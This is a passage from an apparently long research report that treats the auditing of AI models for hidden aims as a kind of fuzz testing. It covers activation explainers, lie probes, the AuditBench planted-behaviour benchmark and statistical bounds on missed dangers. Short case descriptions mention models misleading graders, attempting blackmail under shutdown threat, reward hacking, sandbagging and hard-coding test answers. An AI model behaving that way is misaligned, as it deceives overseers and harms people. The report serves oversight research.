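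The lens can name only concepts that have their own token. For example, "prompt injection" (hiding instructions to a model in the material it reads) shows up as two separate words that a reader has to connect. Some readouts make no sense. The researchers also found that well-practised processing can bypass what the lens reads. They therefore call the lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools and don't claim that monitoring its readouts is enough.

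### Asking an activation explainer

An activation explainer replaces the word list with sentences. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the tester inserts the suspect model's activations into a second model along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" If *v* is a copied activation and *h* is what the second model would normally have computed at that position, it continues with

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

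This gives the inserted part the same length as *h*, so the tester can use activations of different sizes without adjusting anything.

The explainer's training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that asked it to predict neighbouring words. None came from models with hidden behaviour. Even so, the explainer could reveal a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its lead was much larger on the secret words.

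Their most relevant experiment for a search without a hypothesis used six models trained to give bad advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. The researchers gave the explainer the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and always asked it, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which doesn't hint at danger. An auditing agent read the reply and guessed what had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as risky investments. To score higher, it had to say that the model was misaligned or that something was off. However, five of the six models barely misbehaved outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

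Another test checked whether an explainer merely reconstructs the surrounding text. The researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the explainer activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt didn't contain these facts, so the explainer was getting some information from the activations. The 14% is low, but the models had learned the facts unreliably.

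Karvonen and colleagues warn that the explainer often guesses wrongly, and that it doesn't express uncertainty because they didn't train it to. This matters when a judge has to decide which of thousands of its answers to believe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* finds flaws in the conversations and the word-prediction task used for training. It proposes better data and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that a better training task would help most.

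Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question as well. They train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so nobody has to supply answers about what the activations contain. In their experiments, the descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

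Anthropic used this method when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night. The explainer's descriptions suggested that the model already represented the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A list of dangers probably would not have included this fault. But somebody had already noticed the Russian answers, so the explainer helped diagnose the fault but did not detect it.

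Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on the model's testing) includes a case closer to dangerous cognition. The model had to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to true. According to the descriptions, the model was reasoning about how to mislead whatever would grade its work, though it didn't write any of this reasoning down.

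Descriptions can also be false. They often include details that aren't in the text the model was reading, such as a made-up quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts that way.

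They also built a judge to detect when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't mention it. For each transcript, they drew 50 tokens at random, generated a description for each, and had a language model decide whether any description showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time. To see how often it raised false alarms, they ran it on 50 transcripts of real programming work, and it flagged two. In both, the user and the model were discussing how to design tests. The descriptions had correctly identified that subject, but the judge wrongly treated it as evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

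Checking each transcript against 50 descriptions gives the judge 50 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one description in 1,200, independently each time, it would still flag about 4% of innocent transcripts.

### A million features, twenty of them dangerous

Suppose that an autoencoder produces a million features, 20 of which are dangerous. A judge flags 90% of the dangerous features and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 18 dangerous features and about 10,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged feature is dangerous is

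$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 999{,}980} = \frac{18}{10{,}018} \approx 0.18\%.$$

If a person needs five minutes to examine each of the 10,018 flags, examining them all takes about 835 hours, or 21 forty-hour weeks. The person would see more than 500 false alarms for every real danger, and might well stop taking the flags seriously before finding a real one. For half of the flags to be real, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 56,000.

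The figures in this example are invented, but researchers have screened activations on a comparable scale. They ran Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method on about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, and the judge flagged 198 (0.2%) as showing unspoken awareness of a test. Even if every flag was wrong, the judge's false-alarm rate on this material was only about 0.2%, which would mean about 2,100 false alarms and 177 hours of work in the example. But nobody knows how many aware positions the judge missed, so it may have achieved the low rate by missing most of them.

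A second check can reduce the work if it doesn't repeat the judge's mistakes. Another language model reading the same misleading label would probably make the same error. A causal intervention gives different evidence because it changes the feature and measures how the model being studied then behaves.

Gurnee and colleagues did this with the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The lens ranked words such as "fake" and "fictional" highly while the model read the emails. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. It still declined in most runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The words were therefore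 part of the reason for its good behaviour, which the ranking alone could not have shown.

For the million features, an automated version would strengthen and suppress each flagged feature in a fixed set of situations and count the harmful actions. Suppose this check keeps 80% of the dangerous features and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous features left | Harmless features left | Hours of human triage |
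|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 18 | 10,000 | 835 |
| Judge and causal check | 14 | 200 | 18 |

The check saves about 817 hours of human work, and about one flag in 15 is now real. It also misses about four more of the 20 dangerous features, so the whole procedure finds 72% of them.

Automation replaces human work with computation. Checking 10,018 features takes about a million answers, with 50 from the changed model and 50 from the unchanged one for each feature. Fifty may be too few. If changing a feature causes harm in only 1% of answers, a sample of 50 will contain no harmful answers about 60% of the time. A feature that matters only in unusual situations may have no effect on the fixed set of prompts.

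The causal check also needs a description of danger, because the system that counts harmful actions needs criteria for which actions are harmful. A quietly biased recommendation is harder to recognise than an obvious harm like blackmail.

### Does the list of dangers come back?

Each of these judges again depends on a list of dangers. The probe needs labelled lies, and the reader of labels needs a description of what to look for. The explainer can answer an open question, but somebody still needs a rule for which answers are alarming. In Barr and colleagues' terms, all three are closer to a specified oracle than to an implicit one. If the list omits a danger, the search may reach it, but the judge will not flag it.

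Defenders of the approach can reply that fuzzing also specified which failures to look for while leaving the inputs open. AddressSanitizer's rule against reading outside a block of memory could catch Heartbleed without anyone having described a heartbeat message with a false length. Similarly, a rule against saying what you believe to be false could catch a lie on a subject that nobody had anticipated.

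The evidence supports this reply for new examples of a danger that people have already described. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained mostly on lies that can be identified from the transcript, and they also detected denials of hidden goals and false statements about politics. Finding such examples is a benefit of open-ended search, since a tester who chose the situations by hand might have missed the ones in which the model lies.

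A detector that is told what to look for may also catch some new dangers, as long as they lead to a familiar sign. If a model develops an aim that nobody has thought of, such as keeping a particular company's data from being deleted, and lies when asked about its aims, a lie detector can flag the lie without any description of the aim. Fuzzing benefited from something similar on a large scale. A missing length check, a loop that runs too far and a careless reuse of memory are different mistakes that all end in a forbidden memory access, so a short list of failures covered a great many causes.

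Dangerous cognition may not converge on a few signs to the same degree. The model that had rationalised its hostility (the "Fanatic") didn't believe it was lying, and perhaps the Bird Labs model didn't either when it talked to free users. A model can also mislead people with true statements, or never be asked a question that would force it to lie. Gurnee and colleagues think that a harmful habit could become so automatic that it bypasses what the lens reads.

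The reply fails if a danger produces none of the signs on the list. Fuzzing has the same limit, as Apple's certificate fault shows. It found faults nobody had described in places nobody had suspected, but nearly all were kinds of failure somebody had already written a rule for.

A broader description of what to look for would help somewhat. A language model asked whether anything in a description seems wrong can draw on much more than any written list contains. But broad questions are likely to raise more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate in the example of the million features rose from 1% to 5%, triage would take about 4,170 hours. Karvonen and colleagues' open question also led the auditing agent to the subject of the bad advice but did not establish that anything was wrong with the advice.

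People can also add to the list of things to look for as they learn, as they did when they wrote new sanitizers. For example, researchers first saw models write that they suspected a test, and then built judges to look for the same suspicion in a model's internals when the model doesn't mention it.

Researchers can measure how well a judge generalises beyond its description by deliberately leaving something out of that description. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) sets up this kind of test for a lie probe. The researchers train the probe on replies from a model instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then score it on three other settings from the same collection of lies. Somebody had already recognised and labelled the lies in those settings too. Of the four models in the study, only Llama had data for all three.

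## What a finding and an empty search are worth

To find out how many faults a fuzzer misses, testers have to run it on a program whose faults they already know. A search inside a model has to be tested the same way. Software researchers have more experience with such tests and have gotten some of them wrong.

### Counting crashes

The simplest way to compare two fuzzers is to run both on the same program and count the inputs that crash it. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found problems with the experiments in all of them. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, a version of AFL that Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury had modified to favour rarely taken paths.

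On a small program called nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, however, AFLFast had the higher median, about 1,250 against 400 for AFL. Nearly three fifths of the papers seem to have compared single runs, which could easily have made the worse fuzzer look better. The results also depended on the starting files: AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file, but when both fuzzers started from a few small files, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23.

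The number of crashes is also a poor guide to the number of faults. AFL treats a crash as unique if it has a new coverage record. Klees and colleagues checked this on the program cxxfilt by applying every later patch and grouping the crashing inputs by the patch that stopped the crash. All 57,142 "unique" crashes were fixed by just nine patches, or about 6,300 crashes per fault. A common alternative, which compares the lists of functions running at the time of the crash, also over-counted, with an average of about 46 lists per fault. About 16% of the lists also appeared with a second fault, so a tester who removed duplicates this way could have discarded a real finding.

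A later review, *SoK* (2024), covered 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and again identified typical pitfalls in how researchers design these experiments.

Flags on a model's activations probably need the same caution. When a judge flags 198 positions in a set of transcripts, all of them could come from a handful of test scenarios. The nearest equivalent to a patch would be a change to the model that makes a whole group of flags disappear, such as removing one direction from its activations.

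### Putting faults in on purpose

Klees and colleagues recommend measuring fuzzers against known faults. One way to get these is to insert them, as in the LAVA-M benchmark, which has 2,265 artificial bugs in four small Unix programs. The bugs are all the same kind, in which the program reads or writes outside its memory if the input contains one particular "magic" value.

In *Magma* (2020), Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M. In the program with the most bugs (2,136), AFL++ triggered 819, honggfuzz 750, and the other five fuzzers one each. AFL++ and honggfuzz have features that help them guess magic values, which is useful, but the benchmark exaggerates its importance. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes more generally that inserted bugs may not resemble the ones people write, so fuzzers can improve on the benchmark without improving on real programs.

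Mutation analysis evaluates a test method without relying on a fixed list of bugs. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and testers count how many of these "mutants" the method detects. For example, changing the multiplication in the image parser to an addition would produce the version that divides by width plus height. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) tested four fuzzers on 141,278 mutations, which they made by applying 31 kinds of change to seven programs.

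The best of the four, AFL++, reached the changed code in 30.9% of the mutants and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. With AddressSanitizer it detected 34.2% of the mutants it reached, but only 9.1% of the total. These figures imply that it reached fewer mutants (about 27%), probably because the checks slow the program down. The low totals are partly unavoidable, since earlier studies found that 10% to 23% of mutants may behave exactly like the original program. But most of the missed mutants that the researchers examined by hand did behave differently, and few could have been found by watching for crashes.

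This is strong evidence that fuzzers miss many faults because they cannot recognise them, provided that mutants are reasonable stand-ins for real faults. To support that assumption, Görz and colleagues matched 71 of 100 recent publicly listed vulnerabilities to one of their mutations.

### Reached, triggered and detected

The Magma benchmark uses real bugs. Hazimeh and colleagues took 118 bugs from old reports and put them back into current versions of seven widely used programs. For each bug, they added a small check that records when the program reaches the faulty line and when the conditions for the fault hold. The checks can show that a fuzzer reached a bug without triggering it, or triggered it without detecting it because nothing visible happened.

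One of the bugs, in the PNG-reading library libpng, resembles the web server's division by 4,312 minus the padding. The program divides by zero only if an ordinary colour image is exactly 1,431,655,765 pixels wide, because three times that width plus 1 is 2³², which becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug.

In 24-hour runs, the seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. All seven reached one bug in OpenSSL within ten seconds, but some took 20 hours on average to trigger it. A bug in libpng lets two requests for the size of the same colour table return different answers. No sanitizer can detect this bug without a description of what the program should do.

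The researchers had triggering inputs for only 45% of the 118 bugs, and they say that only those bugs give a reliable measure. Some of the others may be impossible to trigger. Benchmarks also become outdated. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that 57 of the 138 bugs in an older version of the benchmark no longer applied because the programs had changed. In 24 hours, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the 127 bugs in the updated benchmark and triggered 43.

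Magma's distinction gives a simple formula for the chance of finding a fault:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{reached}) \times P(\text{detected} \mid \text{triggered}).$$

The last factor is how sensitive the oracle is. A search of a model can fail at the same steps, though the parallel is this report's own. In the Bird Labs example, an auditor who asked about computer chips as a free user would have raised the right subject without triggering the hidden behaviour.

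### An auditing game with human teams

For AI models, the counterpart of an inserted bug is a planted behaviour. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. They then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

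Two of the techniques in that work get around the model's role as an assistant, because the model may have learned to keep a secret only in that role. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only four teams and one hidden objective. If the teams count as independent tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Auditors did worse in another game, by Taylor and others, in which the models deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify the underperforming ones.

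Human teams are scarce, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and others therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents but kept the model from the game by Marks and others.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one model to 56, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

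The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop confessing. The stronger method used confessions as examples of what to avoid, while the weaker one used only answers from which the confessions had been removed. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

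The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the target to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
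| User messages written by the target, in batches | 53.2% |
| Answers that start with words chosen for the target, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second model wrote the batches of up to 100 varied prompts at once. All of these tools except the last are black-box, meaning they use only the target's input and output text. The researchers also tested five tools that use the target's internals. Two of them push the activations in a chosen direction. The other three are a sparse autoencoder, an activation explainer and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into words.

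The internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, where their average success rate was 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Nothing worked well on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

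Internal tools helped in some cases. One behaviour is scepticism towards regulating AI that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation explainer. Two of the batch tools succeeded in 15 runs each.

None of the internal tools helped the agent discover that a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

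### A good tool in an agent's hands

Running the full agent is expensive, so the researchers also tested each tool on its own. They ran it on a fixed set of prompts, gave all the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it for ten guesses. Some tools did well in this test but did not help the agent.

One reason is that the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have given the target plain text to continue, it never did. The agent also spent effort on false leads, because a model whose activations the researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have.

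The agent sometimes had correct evidence and still failed to identify the behavior. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the conversation summaries directly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

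When a fuzzer crashes a program, the crash is already a finding and doesn't need interpreting. The tester may not know what caused it, but the fuzzer has saved an input that reproduces it. With a feature label, someone has to guess what the label means and then design a test of that guess.

AuditBench is also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the agent is instructed to identify a planted behaviour and all 56 models have one. So the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. A run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

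### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

The researchers warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose in ordinary training. They planted each behaviour by briefly training a model on a single subject. Minder and others have found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, and that simple techniques can sometimes reveal the subject of the training data. A tendency that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned may not leave such a small, readable change.

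The way researchers plant a behaviour can also favour particular tools. Giving the target plain text to continue worked best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates of 82.6% and 86.6%, as one would expect if the tool gets the model to write something like those documents. Developers who accidentally gave a model a harmful aim would be unlikely to have also trained it on 40,000 documents describing that aim. Fuzzers that guess magic values have a similar advantage on LAVA-M. The researchers also adjusted their tools using 12 models with 6 of the 14 behaviours, so the tools may suit those behaviours better than others.

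In other ways a natural fault might be easier to find. Nobody would have deliberately trained the model to hide it, and the agent found some behaviours, such as flattery, just by chatting with the model. But a more capable model with a harmful aim might hide it better than Llama does. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors should test their tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which models best resemble future systems.

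The scoring also makes undirected searches particularly hard to judge, because the original Llama model has quirks of its own that the researchers didn't remove. An agent that discovered one of these would have found a real problem but would get no credit for it.

### Estimating what a search has yet to find

When a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash, the tester wants to know how likely it is to find one if it keeps running. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a way to estimate this from ecology. Ecologists catching insects in a rainforest count the species they have seen only once. If there are many, the forest probably holds many others they haven't seen.

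In Böhme's framework, each input is an insect. Its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it crashes. If *f*₁ is the number of species that exactly one input belongs to and *n* is the number of inputs, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is approximately

$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. It works because, if the inputs are shuffled, the last one brings something new exactly when no other input belongs to the same species. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs, so the chance of something new is *f*₁/*n*.

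Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million, so finding a new path should take about 142,000 more inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

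Because a new kind of crash counts as a new species, the chance of finding one can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that an input exposes an error when none has done so yet. The bound covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors it can detect. Without a sanitizer, a Heartbleed request that leaked memory without causing a crash would count as an ordinary path. Böhme compares this to ecologists misidentifying insects. Even experts were right only 60% of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

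### The bias of a guided search

The estimate relies on each species keeping the same chance of turning up, but coverage guidance changes those chances during the search. In the "bad!" example, a fuzzer that starts from "good" and changes one byte at a time might fail the first check 500 times in a row. Those tries all take the same path, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path is zero, although the true chance is 1 in 1,024. The true chance of a crash is zero at that point, but it rises to 1 in 1,024 once the fuzzer has found "badd".

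For the libjpeg-turbo run, Böhme estimates the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever find. If *S* is the number found so far, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). After 12 hours this gives 4,944 + 447²/(2 × 70), or about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours it gives about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 and seemed to have almost stopped finding more, so the first estimate was too high and the second was too low.

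Böhme argues that the bias fades, because a fuzzer that no longer finds new seeds behaves like one without guidance. But a single lucky input can still open up a new region late in the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a specific error increases as a guided search goes on, and they propose estimators that allow for this. More recently, Lee and Böhme found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that a tester who waits for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a threshold wastes seven times as much time as one who uses their new estimator.

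Researchers could make the same kind of estimate for a model by treating features as species. Suppose they run 10,000 prompts and 1,000 features are active on exactly one prompt each. The next prompt should then activate about 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 new features on average. That would help them decide whether to run more prompts, but it would not put an upper limit on the chance of finding something dangerous. Böhme's bound works because a new kind of crash is always a new species, whereas a model could form a harmful plan using only features that have already been active many times.

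### A million trials without an alarm

A simpler bound needs no species. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of situations, and a tester draws *n* situations independently. If the oracle never misses, the chance of seeing no alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

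After an empty search, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If the oracle flags only a share *s* of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity), it raises an alarm in a share *ps* of all trials. Replacing *p* with *ps* in the equation gives

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n s}.$$

For a million trials without an alarm, the bound depends on the sensitivity as follows.

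| Sensitivity *s* | Upper bound on the rate of dangerous cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 30 in a million |
| 0.01 | 300 in a million |
| Unknown | None |

The last row follows from the formula, because *s* could be so close to zero that the bound exceeds 100%. An oracle that never raises an alarm would produce an empty search even if the model behaved dangerously in every trial. Running more trials doesn't help if the sensitivity is unknown.

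Even the best row may not be reassuring. If a model gives 100 million answers a day, a rate of 3 dangerous answers in a million could mean 300 a day, and 30 in a million could mean 3,000.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the situations the tester cares about. If a tester samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the danger depends mainly on the prompt, the search is closer to 1,000 trials than to a million, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000. If a tester instead runs all million trials on risky situations that make up 1% of real use, the bound for those situations is 3 in a million, or 3 in 100 million of all use. But the search provides no bound for the other 99%.

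The 3/*n* bound assumes independent inputs, which guided search doesn't produce. AFL built its inputs from one another, and the chance of a crash could rise later, so 3/*n* isn't a valid bound on what the fuzzer might still find. For Böhme's first 12 hours, 3/*n* would be about 5 in 100 million, far below the Good-Turing figure of 7 in a million.

Bayes' rule better describes an audit that asks whether a model has a hidden aim at all. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% chance that it does. If the audit would detect the aim 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an empty result lowers the chance to 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5%. If the audit would detect it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. The 58% and 22% figures match the best tool's average in AuditBench and the average for its hardest models, but they are only illustrative here because the AuditBench agent always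 makes ten guesses and so never returns an empty result.

### Estimating the sensitivity from planted behaviours

Planted behaviours are a way to replace the unknown *s* with a number. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train copies of the model to have various behaviours, as in AuditBench.
2. Collect cases in which a copy really shows its behaviour. Researchers can check this because they know what they planted and what triggers it.
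3. Run the oracle on those cases with the same alarm threshold as in the real search.
4. Divide the number of cases it flags by the total.

If the oracle flags 30 of 100 independent cases, its estimated sensitivity is 0.3, and a million trials without an alarm give an upper bound of 10 in a million on the failure rate. But 30 of 100 is also compatible with a true sensitivity of about 0.21, so a cautious tester would use a bound of 14 in a million.

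The uncertainty is much greater when estimating what share of the kinds of danger an oracle can recognise. AuditBench has 56 models and thousands of runs, but only 14 behaviours. Even if those 14 were a random sample of possible dangers, an oracle that recognised 7 of them could recognise anywhere between 23% and 77% of all such dangers, and the researchers chose the 14 rather than sampling them at random.

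An average can also hide a failure to detect one kind of behaviour. The probes that caught the Liar 96% of the time mostly missed the Fanatic. If half the planted cases were of each type, the average sensitivity would be about 50%, which would hide the fact that an empty search limits the risk of the Liar's kind of behaviour but provides almost no evidence about the Fanatic's. It is safer to calculate a separate bound for each kind of planted behaviour, though this still leaves out any kind that nobody has thought to plant.

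Software researchers can check their artificial faults against real ones, as Görz and colleagues did with the 100 vulnerabilities. They also warn against modelling artificial faults on past ones, because this favours tests that find familiar problems. They doubt that anyone could have predicted Heartbleed that way. Mutation analysis reduces the problem by making each type of change everywhere it fits in the program. Nobody has an equivalent for dangerous cognition, since a random change to a model's weights would be more likely to make the model perform worse than to give it a hidden aim.

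A comparable check for models would need a collection of dangers that arose in ordinary training and that people found without using the oracle being tested. Until such a collection exists, sensitivity measured on planted behaviours is best treated as a guess at sensitivity to natural dangers, and probably an overestimate. If an oracle catches 20% of planted cases but only 2% of natural ones, a million trials without an alarm would seem to give an upper bound of 15 in a million, when the correct bound is 150 in a million.
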